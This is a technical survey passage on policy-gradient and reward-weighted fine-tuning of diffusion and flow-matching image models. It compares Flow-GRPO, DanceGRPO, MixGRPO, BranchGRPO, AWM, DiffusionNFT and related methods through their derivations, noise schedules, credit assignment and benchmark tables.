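VMPO-Diff reached the highest rewards and lost the most diversity. Its advantage probably comes from the intermediate rewards, not from minimising variance. VMPO-R2G, which uses the variance loss without intermediate rewards, scored about the same as GRPO on HPSv2 and no better on ImageReward, given reported errors of about 0.08. On text rendering with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, VMPO-Diff raised accuracy from 0.59 to 0.91. The released Flow-GRPO model, trained with a larger batch on more GPUs, scored 0.92.

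These experiments barely test heavy reuse of samples. Each round made only two updates from 128 new trajectories, and Ou and colleagues added a KL penalty to keep the model close to the one from the previous round. The method may tolerate old samples better than PPO does, but two updates per round are too few to show it.

### Scoring the step that the sampler took

An importance ratio makes sense only if training evaluates the same kind of step that sampling took. Classifier-free guidance makes this easy to get wrong. DDPO samples with a guidance weight of 5, so if training adjusts only the prompt-conditioned prediction, the sampler multiplies any change to it by five.

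When Black and colleagues used reward-weighted regression and trained only the prediction made with the prompt, performance deteriorated rapidly after the first round. They suspected that each update left the guidance weight badly calibrated, which degraded the next round's images and then the training on them. They therefore held the guidance weight constant and used the guided prediction in training as well as in sampling. This made no difference after one round but was essential for later ones.

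They tested using guidance during training only with the version of reward-weighted regression that keeps the top tenth of images. The case for it is stronger with DDPO, because the estimator needs the density of the step the sampler actually took, including guidance. Xu and colleagues also kept training and evaluation consistent, but did so by turning guidance off in both.

DPOK also froze the weights of its batch normalisation layers at their pretrained values to stabilise training. Batch normalisation can rescale a network's internal values using statistics of the images in each batch. The same noisy image could then get a different mean in training than in sampling, so its ratio would differ from 1 before any update. Fan and colleagues report no comparison with and without the freeze. Since they trained only LoRA's added weights, the freeze may have been little more than a precaution.

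## Where should the sampler add noise, and which steps should get the credit?

The score-function estimator needs random denoising steps, but flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev normally have none. They generate an image by following an ordinary differential equation (ODE), so the starting noise fully determines the image, as it does with DDIM.

Two methods from May 2025, *Flow-GRPO* and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), replace the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds fresh noise during sampling. The developer must then choose how much noise to add and at which steps. This choice also affects how easily the program can trace a reward back to the step responsible for it.

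### Turning a deterministic sampler into a random one

A flow-matching model mixes an image with noise in a straight line:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

so $t=1$ is pure noise and $t=0$ is the finished image. The network learns to predict the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$, and the ordinary sampler follows $dx_t = v_\theta\,dt$ from $t=1$ down to $t=0$. (The prompt is left out here for brevity.)

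Simply adding noise to each step would leave that noise in the picture, so the sampler also has to remove a matching amount. Flow-GRPO uses the equation

$$dx_t = \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big]dt + \sigma_t\,dw,$$

where $dw$ is an increment of Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of adding many small Gaussian draws, and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. Substituting the true velocity into the inner brackets gives $x_t + (1-t)(\epsilon - x_0) = \epsilon$. The brackets therefore hold the model's estimate of the noise in $x_t$. Because $t$ is decreasing, the extra term subtracts some of this estimated noise to make room for the fresh noise.

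The two effects cancel exactly in continuous time. If $p_t$ is the density of the noisy images, adding noise spreads it out at the rate $\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\nabla^2 p_t$. Moving every image along the data score at speed $\tfrac12\sigma_t^2$ changes the density by

$$-\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\!\cdot\!\big(p_t\nabla\log p_t\big) = -\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\,\nabla^2 p_t,$$

since $p_t\nabla\log p_t = \nabla p_t$. For a flow-matching model the data score is the noise estimate times $-1/t$, which gives the term in Flow-GRPO's equation. The SDE and the ODE therefore have the same marginals, meaning the same distribution of noisy images at every $t$, although individual trajectories differ. The pretrained network needs no retraining.

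A program takes steps of a finite size $\Delta t$:

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon_t .$$

This step is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_t^2\Delta t$, so the log-probabilities, importance ratios and KL penalties from the earlier sections apply to it.

The two methods use different noise schedules. Flow-GRPO sets $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, with $a = 0.7$ by default. (The formula is infinite at $t=1$, so the first step needs a finite substitute.) DanceGRPO uses a constant $\sigma_t = 0.3$. For a step size of 0.1, the standard deviation of the noise added in one step is:

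| Time $t$ | Flow-GRPO | DanceGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (mostly noise) | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 (nearly finished) | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Flow-GRPO therefore explores mainly while the image is taking shape. DanceGRPO also has an SDE for ordinary diffusion models, so the same algorithm can train Stable Diffusion 1.4, FLUX.1-dev and video models.

### What the two methods achieved

Flow-GRPO trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three tasks, with groups of 24 images and a KL penalty.

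| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| GenEval, right attribute on the right object | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Text-rendering accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 |

(The starting PickScore of 22.34 quoted earlier is the base model's score on DrawBench, a different set of prompts.)

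During training, the GenEval reward gave partial credit. For counting prompts, the reward was one minus the relative error, so an image with three giraffes instead of four earned 0.75. Partial credit provides a usable signal on prompts that the model nearly always fails.

The model also improved on types and numbers of objects it had not trained on. Its GenEval score on 20 unseen types of object rose from 0.64 to 0.90. When it trained on two to four objects, its accuracy on five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48, though it still failed about half the time.

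Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the preference predictor HPSv2.1 and raised the score from 0.239 to 0.365, compared with 0.297 in their own run of DDPO. On FLUX.1-dev, training on HPSv2.1 alone raised that score from 0.304 to 0.372 but lowered GenEval from 0.659 to 0.561. When they added CLIP's measure of how well the image matches the prompt as a second reward, HPSv2.1 reached only 0.343, but GenEval rose to 0.687.

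### How much noise is enough?

With very little noise, the images in a group are nearly the same and the factor $1/\sigma_t$ makes the gradient estimate noisy. When *Flow-GRPO* tested this on text rendering, learning was slow at $a=0.1$, sped up as $a$ rose to 0.7, and was no faster at 1.0. With still more noise, the images became so poor that every reward was zero and training failed. Xue and colleagues found that reducing the noise below 0.3 clearly hurt performance, while raising it above 0.3 sometimes left visible noise in the fine-tuned model's images.

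Why does extra noise spoil the images, if the marginals are the same? The cancellation is exact only for infinitely small steps. Take one-number images whose distribution should stay at $\mathcal N(0,1)$, and let each step add noise of variance $h$:

$$x' = \Big(1-\frac h2\Big)x + \sqrt h\,\epsilon, \qquad \text{with variance } \Big(1-\frac h2\Big)^2 + h = 1 + \frac{h^2}{4}.$$

After a single step, the variance is 0.25% too high at $h = 0.1$ and 25% too high at $h = 1$. Adding more noise or taking fewer steps therefore leaves unwanted noise in the picture. A better formula can avoid this. In the example, $x' = e^{-h/2}x + \sqrt{1-e^{-h}}\,\epsilon$ keeps the variance at 1 for any $h$.

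Flow-GRPO speeds up training by using lower-quality images, sampled with 10 noisy steps instead of the 40 deterministic steps used in evaluation. The ten-step images have blurred details and colours that drift, but cutting the number of training steps per image from 40 to 10 made training more than four times faster with no loss in the final reward. Most of the speedup comes from using less compute per image. Reducing the steps to five didn't reliably help and sometimes slowed training.

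Poor images can still be useful because the method only compares images within a group. If the ten-step image with the correct spelling would also have been the better image after 40 steps, the comparison is still correct. This assumption should be safer for spelling or counting than for fine texture, which the short schedule damages directly.

### Training with noise and deploying without it

Developers usually remove the sampler's noise after training. With a perfect pretrained model, this would not change the distribution of generated images. After fine-tuning it can, because the reward is computed only on finished images and nothing forces the network's output to remain the score of the noisy image distribution.

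Sheng and colleagues study the reward gap, which is the difference in expected reward between the noisy and deterministic samplers after training. Their noise parameter $\eta$ is 0 for the ODE and 1 for a standard diffusion sampler. Flow-GRPO's $a = 0.7$ corresponds to an $\eta$ of about 0.5.

They solve some simple cases exactly. In one of them, the images are single numbers and training shifts their mean towards 1. The noisy sampler multiplies the effect of a change in the network's output by $1+\eta^2$, but it also forgets earlier shifts more quickly. These effects nearly cancel. If $m$ is the mean with noise, the mean without it is

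$$m\cdot\frac{1-e^{-T^2/2}}{1-e^{-(1+\eta^2)T^2/2}},$$

where $T$ is here the length of the noising process in continuous time. The two means become equal as $T$ grows. The theorem states that the reward gap is at most about $\tfrac12 e^{-T^2}$, but these formulas give $\tfrac12 e^{-T^2/2}$, which is larger though still tiny for a long process.

For general networks, they prove that the gap is at most a constant times $\max(\eta,\eta^2)$. The constant depends on how sharply the network and the reward can change, and its value is unknown for a real image model. The bound therefore shows how the gap can grow with the noise but gives little information about the gap's actual size.

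Sheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO on ImageReward for 200 steps, using a sampler that allows $\eta$ above 1 without the leftover noise that the simple formula produces.

| Noise in training, $\eta$ | ImageReward, sampled without noise | ImageReward, sampled with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The base model scored 0.32 without noise, so most of the improvement remained after the switch. The best setting was $\eta = 1.2$. With PickScore as the training reward, the three settings were almost tied, at 21.11, 21.17 and 21.10, so 1.2 is not clearly the best setting for every reward.

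They conclude that the gap consistently narrows during training, but their results only partly support this. In the PickScore run, the gap measured by ImageReward shrank from 0.160 to 0.020 over 1,400 steps, but the gap in PickScore, the reward being optimised, moved between 0.09 and 0.18 with no clear trend. The initial gap of 0.160 existed before any fine-tuning, so it must come from finite steps and an imperfect network. When the reward collapsed at step 1,476, the PickScore gap jumped to 0.907, so a sudden rise in the gap could be a useful warning sign.

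### Why images with a shared prefix are easier to compare

*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that standard GRPO gives every step of a trajectory the same advantage. Branching copies a partly denoised image and finishes the copies with different noise, which gives the program more information about which steps deserve credit.

Suppose that generation has an early step A and a late step B, and the reward is $\epsilon_A + \epsilon_B$. The program draws two values for the early noise and finishes each one twice:

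| Image | $\epsilon_A$ | $\epsilon_B$ | Reward | Reward minus the average of all four | Reward minus the average for the same $\epsilon_A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | −3 | −3 | −1 |

Image 2 got bad noise at step B, but its good start gives it a positive advantage in the full group, so the update would reinforce that noise. Image 3 got good noise at step B after a bad start, so the update would discourage that noise. Comparing each image only with the one that shares its prefix gives every late step an advantage with the correct sign. For step A, the program can average the rewards of the images that share each early draw, which gives 2 and −2.

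Branching does not by itself bias the gradient. The sampler generates the shared prefix before it draws the later noise, so the average reward of the other images with that prefix is a valid baseline. But sharing a prefix removes only the effect of noise from before the branch, so later noise still affects the comparison unless the remaining steps are deterministic.

DanceGRPO uses the simplest form of this idea by giving every image in a group the same starting noise. Xue and colleagues found that varying the starting noise within a group always led to reward hacking and unstable training on video. They support this mainly with example frames, but the finding is at least consistent with the variance that a random starting point adds.

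### Should training begin with the early steps or the late ones?

Another way to simplify credit assignment is to train only some of the steps. DPPO, a 2024 method for robots controlled by diffusion models, can freeze the early denoising steps and fine-tune only the last few. This saves memory and computation, and it leaves few random draws between a trained step and the final action.

*Towards Better Alignment* (2025) applies a related idea to images in a framework called B²-DiffuRL. Training begins with the final steps and gradually extends to earlier ones. The sampler branches at the start of each training interval, so images from the same branch point differ only because of what happened inside the interval. The framework can be combined with DDPO or DPOK.

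*MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) goes in the opposite direction. It starts with the noisiest steps, which set the overall composition, and moves towards the finished image.

Most of the evidence on images favours the early steps. He and colleagues made one step random at a time and found that the reward varied most when that step was one of the first three. Xue and colleagues found that the first 30% of steps contributed disproportionately to learning, although training on them alone was worse than training on the full sequence. In MixGRPO, training only the first four steps throughout reached an ImageReward of 1.580, close to the 1.629 reached with a moving window.

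This doesn't make late-first training a mistake, because late steps are easier to learn from, and changes to the early steps caused most of the loss of diversity in Barceló and colleagues' experiments on faces. The MixGRPO ablation compared fixed, random and forward-moving windows but no backward-moving one, so it doesn't settle which order is better.

### Confining the noise to a window

MixGRPO adds noise only inside a window of four steps out of 25 and trains only those four. The other steps follow the ODE. The window moves forward by one step every 25 training iterations. DanceGRPO adds noise at all 25 steps, even when it trains on only some of them. The table shows the results for FLUX.1-dev.

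| Method | Steps trained | Steps with noise | Seconds per iteration | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 14, at random | 25 | 291 | 0.356 | 1.436 |
| DanceGRPO | 4, at random | 25 | 150 | 0.334 | 1.335 |
| DanceGRPO | First 4 | 25 | 150 | 0.333 | 1.235 |
| MixGRPO | 4, moving window | 4 | 149 | 0.369 | 1.645 |
| MixGRPO-Flash | First 4 | 4 | 83 | 0.357 | 1.624 |

The two rows in which only the first four steps are trained are the cleanest comparison. Confining the noise to those steps raised ImageReward from 1.235 to 1.624, even though the Flash version uses far fewer network evaluations to generate its images. Lower variance may explain the gain. In the chain of equal steps, the variance of the estimate from one step is one more than the number of random steps, so it falls from 26 to 5 when only 4 of the 25 steps are random. Images with less added noise may also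 be easier for the reward model to judge.

MixGRPO also changes how it adds the noise, using a sampler designed to leave fewer artefacts. The new sampler explains little of the gain, since ImageReward was 1.645 with it and 1.629 with the standard SDE.

MixGRPO-Flash is faster because the deterministic steps need no probabilities and can use a more efficient ODE solver. Li and colleagues use this solver only after the window of random steps. When they used it before the window, it introduced errors that the random steps then amplified.

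Adding noise only within a window biases the gradient estimate, because the deterministic steps also depend on the weights but contribute nothing to the estimate. For example, if only the last step of the two-step chain is random, the expected reward is $\theta^4 + 0.25$. At $\theta = 0.5$ its gradient is 0.5, but the estimate from the random step averages 0.25. The missing half comes from the effect of $\theta$ on the deterministic step. Moving the window trains the omitted steps later, after the weights have changed.

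### Branching at every step

TempFlow-GRPO turns the experiment with one random step at a time into a training method. It follows the ODE to a chosen step, adds several draws of noise there to create separate branches, and finishes each branch with the ODE. He and colleagues repeat this for every step, using four starting noises and six branches from each.

Branching at each step in turn assigns credit precisely, but it also changes the objective. In the two-step chain, it gives average estimates of 0.25 and 0.25. Their sum is 0.5, the exact gradient of $\theta^4$, which is the expected reward of the chain without noise. The gradient for the ordinary noisy chain was 0.75. More generally, when the noise is small, branching at every step approximates the gradient for the deterministic sampler. This looks like an advantage, since people normally deploy that sampler.

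TempFlow-GRPO also multiplies each step's loss by the standard deviation of its noise. For equal step sizes, this cancels the ninefold difference in the gradient factor between $t=0.1$ and $t=0.9$. TempFlow-GRPO describes the weighting as a way to prioritise the early steps, but its own formula makes the steps' contributions equal.

The weighting partly corrects a side effect of dividing rewards by their standard deviation. When images differ only in the noise added at one step, that standard deviation is roughly the amount of noise times the strength of its effect on the reward, so the division removes both factors. Multiplying by the amount of noise restores the first, but a step that barely affects the reward still counts as much as one that strongly affects it. Near the end of generation, where rewards hardly differ between branches, the division may amplify errors in the reward model.

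On GenEval, TempFlow-GRPO reached 0.97 after 3,800 training steps, compared with 0.88 for Flow-GRPO. TempFlow-GRPO took about 2,000 steps to reach 0.95, and Flow-GRPO took 5,600. In the ablation, the noise weights had the largest effect, raising the score at 1,200 steps from 0.82 to 0.92. Branching added about 0.05, and comparing only images with the same starting noise added 0.02.

Comparing the methods by number of training steps, however, ignores the extra computation that branching adds to each one. If all ten denoising steps get their own 24 branches, one prompt needs about 1,120 network evaluations for sampling, compared with 240 for 24 independent images, and ten times as many calls to the reward model. TempFlow-GRPO was still ahead on PickScore when He and colleagues compared the methods by GPU hours.

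### A tree of images

*BranchGRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the noise at every step and uses branching to save computation as well. One starting noise branches in two at step 0 of a 20-step sampler, and every branch splits again at steps 3, 6 and 9, which gives 16 finished images. The images share their early steps, so each needs an average of 13.68 network evaluations instead of 20.

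Each point in the tree gets the average reward of the finished images that descend from it. The program then normalizes these averages among points at the same depth by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Averaging over several descendants makes an early step's credit depend less on later noise, which a shared prefix alone can't do.

A variant weights the descendants by their probability. This counts probability twice, since the sampler already produces likely paths more often. It is also fragile in high dimensions. For a latent image of 16,384 numbers, the log-density of even one step has a standard deviation of about 90 across samples, so exact weighting would give almost all the weight to a single descendant.

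Two branches can share part of their noise. With the default setting, $s=4$, the correlation between their noise is $1/(1+s^2)$, or about 6%. At $s=1$ it is 50%, which makes the branches more alike and fits the slower learning that Li and colleagues observed there. The early instability they found at $s=8$ is harder to explain, because raising $s$ from 4 to 8 only lowers the correlation from 6% to 1.5%.

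| Method on FLUX.1-dev, in the BranchGRPO experiments | Seconds per iteration | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO, all steps trained | 698 | 0.360 | 1.612 |
| MixGRPO | 289 | 0.359 | 1.594 |
| BranchGRPO | 493 | 0.363 | 1.603 |
| BranchGRPO, some depths skipped in training | 314 | 0.369 | 1.625 |
| BranchGRPO combined with MixGRPO | 148 | 0.363 | 1.598 |

The savings in time are substantial, but the differences in quality are small and the rankings vary between papers. In the MixGRPO paper, MixGRPO beats DanceGRPO on ImageReward by 1.645 to 1.436; here it loses by 1.594 to 1.612. Both papers use the same base model but different numbers of steps. It is reasonable to believe that these methods make training faster, but much less clear that any of them produces better images than a well-tuned baseline.

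### Giving each step its own reward

An exact value function $V$ would make branching unnecessary. The credit for the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ is $V(x_{t-1},c) - V(x_t,c)$, the change in the expected final reward. Using this difference in place of the final reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged and removes the noise from earlier and later steps. In the chain of 50 equal steps with one shared parameter, it lowers the variance to $2/T = 0.04$, compared with 0.53 when the value function is used only as a baseline.

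Estimating $V$ is the hard part. He and colleagues note that it is difficult to train a reward model on half-denoised images because they are ambiguous. VMPO-Diff, described earlier, scores predictions of the finished image instead. But if the prediction misses a benefit that appears only later, the step that caused it gets too little credit. The 2026 paper *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* addresses this by modelling both immediate and delayed effects.

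### Which changes preserve the gradient?

This table compares the designs using rewards with a valid baseline, before any division by a standard deviation.

| Design | Effect on the expected gradient |
|---|---|
| Same starting noise for the whole group | None |
| Training on a random subset of noisy steps | Same direction, smaller size |
| Shared prefix, with random steps afterwards | None |
| Training only the late or only the early steps | Omits the other steps' terms |
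| MixGRPO's window | Changes the sampler and omits the deterministic steps' terms |
| TempFlow-GRPO's branching at every step | Approximates the gradient for the deterministic sampler |
| TempFlow-GRPO's noise weights | Change the balance between steps |
| BranchGRPO's average over descendants | None |
| BranchGRPO's selection of images by reward | Can bias the gradient |

BranchGRPO's normalisation at each depth also changes the relative weight of the steps. A biased design can still work better in practice, but a higher reward after a fixed number of updates doesn't show that it estimates the original gradient more accurately.

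### Use in industry

In May 2025, Xue and colleagues wrote that production models relied mainly on preference optimisation and on differentiating the reward, because earlier policy-gradient methods were unstable at scale. Companies were already working on newer policy-gradient methods. Researchers at Kuaishou co-wrote Flow-GRPO, and researchers at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong wrote DanceGRPO.

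The clearest case of industrial-scale use is at Tencent, where Li and colleagues applied MixGRPO to the 80-billion-parameter HunyuanImage-3.0 on 512 GPUs and report that training remained stable. They also used it on HunyuanVideo-1.5, where it was more stable than Flow-GRPO and improved the reward more. These are the developers' accounts of their own method, but they show that it can run on models far larger than those in most published comparisons. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, related methods have since spread to speech enhancement, 3D generation and models that control robots.

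## Can the same reward be optimised with a lower-variance training target?

DDPO, Flow-GRPO and similar methods learn from the noise that the sampler adds at each denoising step. One step's noise has only a small effect on the finished image, so multiplying it by the reward gives a training signal with very high variance. Several methods introduced since September 2025 don't use the step probabilities. They generate an image, score it, add fresh noise to it as in pretraining, and train the network on the ordinary denoising loss with a weight that depends on the reward.

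These methods often reach the same reward as Flow-GRPO with several times less computation. Lower variance explains only part of this reduction. The new losses are also biased, unlike the score-function estimator.

### A DDPO step as a regression problem

Flow-matching pretraining regresses the network's output onto the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$. Many pairs of image and noise can produce the same $x_t$, so the network learns to predict their average velocity. That average determines the data score of the noisy images, which is why this training is also called denoising score matching.

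Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, proved that a DDPO step solves the same regression problem with a noisier target. (The Xue of DanceGRPO is a different person.) Let $s$ be the time just after $t$ on the way to the finished image, so $s < t$. Their Theorem 1 states that maximising the log-probability of the step from $x_t$ to $x_s$ is equivalent to minimising

$$\mathbb E\,\big\|\,s_\theta(x_t,t) - \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid x_s)\,\big\|^2,$$

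where $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the data score. In pretraining, the clean image $x_0$ takes the place of the half-denoised image $x_s$.

The proof uses the fact that a sampler with noise level $\sigma_t = \sqrt{2t/(1-t)}$ is the forward process run backwards. Ignoring the error from finite step sizes, pairs $(x_s, x_t)$ from a denoising trajectory then have the same distribution as pairs made by adding noise to a finished image. Flow-GRPO's default noise is about half this level, so the equivalence is not exact for Flow-GRPO.

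Both targets average to the true data score. According to Theorem 2, however, the noisy target has extra variance in each coordinate, equal to

$$\kappa(s,t) = \frac{(1-t)^2 s^2}{t^2\big(t^2(1-s)^2 - s^2(1-t)^2\big)}.$$

The table gives values at $t = 0.5$. The last column assumes that each image is a single number drawn from $\mathcal N(0,1)$, in which case the clean target has a variance of 2.

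| Image used to build the target | Added variance $\kappa$ | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Finished image, $s = 0$ | 0 | 2 |
| $s = 0.4$ | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| $s = 0.45$ | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| $s = 0.49$ | 48 | 50 |

Smaller steps give noisier targets. For a small step $\Delta t$, the added variance is about $(1-t)/(2t\,\Delta t)$, so halving the step size roughly doubles it. The variance of the one-step estimate of the value gradient grows at the same rate, because both contain the same noise.

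The theorems do not involve rewards, but their conclusion still holds when a reward is added. Given $x_0$ and $x_t$, the extra noise in the target has mean zero, so it still averages out when multiplied by an advantage that depends only on $x_0$. Replacing the noisy target with the clean one therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged in the ideal case.

Xue, Ge and colleagues tested the variance claim by pretraining small image models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64 with each target. The noisy target gave consistently worse FID with the same architecture and settings. These runs involved no reward, so they support the theorem but don't show how much the variance matters in fine-tuning.

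### Advantage Weighted Matching

Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) uses the clean target. For fresh samples, its update is the gradient of

$$\mathbb E\Big[A(x_0,c)\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - (\epsilon - x_0)\big\|^2 + \beta\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - v_{\text{pre}}(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $v_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model's velocity. When an image has a positive advantage, training reduces the network's error on noised copies of it. When the advantage is negative, training increases the error. The second term limits drift.

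Like reward-weighted regression, AWM treats the whole generation as one decision, with policy $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$. It differs in using signed advantages, so it also learns from bad images. The likelihood of a finished image is still intractable, and AWM replaces it with the bound

$$-\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\left[\frac{1-t}{t}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\epsilon-x_0)\big\|^2\right] + \text{constant}.$$

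With the sampler of Theorem 1, DDPO's log-probabilities weight squared velocity errors by the same factor, $(1-t)/t$. AWM with that weight would therefore have the same expected gradient as DDPO, but with less noise. Xue, Ge and colleagues found that a weight of 1 for every $t$ worked better in practice. With this uniform weight, the loss is no longer a bound on the likelihood, which is also true of Ho and colleagues' simple loss.

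For samples from an older model, AWM also needs an importance ratio, which it estimates by exponentiating the difference between the old and new models' losses on the same noised images.

The table compares the GPU hours that AWM and Flow-GRPO needed to reach nearly the same score.

| Model and reward | Score | Flow-GRPO | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, OCR accuracy | 0.89 | 415.9 | 17.6 |
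| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.0 | 956.1 | 91.1 |
| FLUX, OCR accuracy | 0.95 | 343.6 | 40.3 |
| FLUX, PickScore | 23.08 | 339.2 | 49.8 |

Both methods scored 0.95 on GenEval with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but AWM used one-eighth of the GPU hours the other needed. With longer training, AWM's OCR accuracy on the same model reached 0.95 after 79 hours.

These savings are large, but the methods differ in more than variance. AWM also trained at four noise levels per image and without classifier-free guidance, so each update needed fewer network evaluations.

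AWM is also sensitive to the weight of its drift penalty. On GenEval, training was fast and stable with weights from 0.4 to 1.0, but a weight of 0.2 could lead to collapse and a weight of 2.0 slowed learning. Taking half the batches from the previous version of the model made little difference.

### DiffusionNFT's positive and negative mixtures

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, arrived at a similar loss without using likelihoods. They first convert each raw reward $R$ into a number between 0 and 1,

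$$r = \frac12 + \frac12\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{R-\bar R}{Z_c},\,-1,\,1\right),$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward and $Z_c$ sets the scale. They interpret $r$ as the probability that the image belongs to a set of good examples. The method then mixes the new velocity $v_\theta$ with the velocity $v_{\text{old}}$ of the model that generated the images:

$$v_\theta^+ = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\,v_\theta, \qquad v_\theta^- = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta\,v_\theta.$$

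With $v = \epsilon - x_0$ as the usual target, the loss is

$$\mathbb E\big[\,r\,\|v_\theta^+ - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v_\theta^- - v\|^2\,\big].$$

For a good image, the loss pulls $v_\theta^+$, and with it $v_\theta$, towards the target. For a bad image, it pulls $v_\theta^-$ towards the target, which pushes $v_\theta$ in the opposite direction because $v_\theta$ enters $v_\theta^-$ with a minus sign. Both mixtures come from the same network, so the method doesn't need to train a separate model of bad images.

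If $v_{\text{old}}$ is the average velocity for the generated images, the best solution is

$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \frac1\beta\,\mathbb E\big[(2r-1)(v-v_{\text{old}})\mid x_t\big].$$

Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to have come from a good image with velocity 1 and $r = 1$, or from a bad one with velocity $-1$ and $r = 0$. The old velocity is then 0. At $\beta = 1$ the solution is 1, the good image's velocity, and at $\beta = 0.5$ it is 2, which overshoots that velocity. A smaller $\beta$ therefore gives a larger update.

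The loss always has a minimum, because expanding it leaves a positive multiple of $\|v_\theta\|^2$ for every image. By contrast, when the advantage is negative, AWM's reward term decreases without limit as the error grows, and only the drift penalty counteracts this.

DiffusionNFT stores only finished images and can generate them with any sampler, including a fast deterministic one. Developers can therefore train with the sampler they intend to deploy, which avoids switching from noisy sampling during training to deterministic sampling at deployment.

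On GenEval, DiffusionNFT raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, whereas Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score was low because Zheng and colleagues turned guidance off. Across four tasks, they report efficiency gains of 3 to 25 times. Training collapsed when it used only the good images, so the negative half of the loss is necessary.

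### From the sampler's noise to a value gradient

Xu and colleagues show that Flow-GRPO, AWM and DiffusionNFT all estimate the value gradient, but from different random quantities. They start with the importance ratio for a whole path in continuous time. For small updates, the part of the loss that carries the reward signal is

$$\mathbb E\left[A(x_0,c)\int \sqrt{2w_t}\;\Delta v\cdot dw\right], \qquad w_t = \frac{(1-t)\,(1+\eta_t)^2}{4\,t\,\eta_t}.$$

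Here $\Delta v$ is the difference between the new velocity and the one that generated the samples, $dw$ is the sampler's noise and $\eta_t$ sets its strength. This stochastic integral is the continuous-time version of multiplying each step's noise by the advantage. Their Theorem 2 replaces it with an ordinary integral that has the same expected value:

$$\mathbb E\left[\int_0^1 (1+\eta_t)\,\Delta v\cdot\nabla_{x_t}V_t(x_t,c)\,dt\right],$$

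where $V_t$ is the expected advantage given the current noisy image. The loss falls when $\Delta v$ points against the value gradient. This is the right direction, because the sampler subtracts the velocity as it moves from noise to image.

The two are equal because of how $V_t$ changes along a trajectory. $V_t$ is an expectation, so it changes only when new noise arrives. A small noise increment $dw$ changes it by $g_t\nabla V_t\cdot dw$, where $g_t$ is the size of the sampler's noise. The final advantage is the starting value plus the sum of these changes. If we multiply it by the noise from one moment and average, every other term averages to zero. Only $g_t\nabla V_t$ remains, and $g_t\sqrt{2w_t} = 1+\eta_t$.

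The program still has to estimate $\nabla V_t$. Flow-GRPO in effect uses the advantage times one step's noise. The alternative is to apply the log-derivative identity again, with the noisy image in place of the weights:

$$\nabla_{x_t}V_t = \mathbb E\big[A(x_0,c)\,\nabla_{x_t}\log q(x_0\mid x_t)\mid x_t\big],$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the generated images and their noised versions. With $v = \epsilon - x_0$, a single finished image gives the estimate

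$$-\frac{1-t}{t}\,A(x_0,c)\,\big(v - v_{\text{old}}(x_t,t)\big).$$

Apart from their weights, AWM and DiffusionNFT both use this estimate. Xu and colleagues call it deterministic because it does not use the sampler's step noise, although it still depends on a randomly generated image. It is unbiased if $\eta_t = 1$ and $v_{\text{old}}$ is exactly the average velocity for the generated images.

One image is a small sample, but the program has already generated a group for the same prompt. Xu and colleagues therefore average over the group:

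$$-\frac{1-t}{t}\cdot\frac{\sum_i K_i\,A_i\,(v_i - v_{\text{old}})}{\sum_i K_i}, \qquad K_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_t-(1-t)x_0^i\|^2}{2h\,t^2}\right),$$

with $v_i = (x_t - x_0^i)/t$. The kernel $K_i$ gives more weight to images that could plausibly have produced $x_t$ when noised. At a bandwidth of $h = 1$ it matches the forward process exactly, and the estimate is unbiased with no more variance than the one-image version. It needs no extra images.

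In the variance measurement on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium described earlier, the noise-based estimate had 13.8 times the variance of the deterministic one. The kernel estimate with $h = 1$ had 67.5% less variance than the deterministic estimate, so the noise-based estimate had about 42 times the variance of the kernel estimate.

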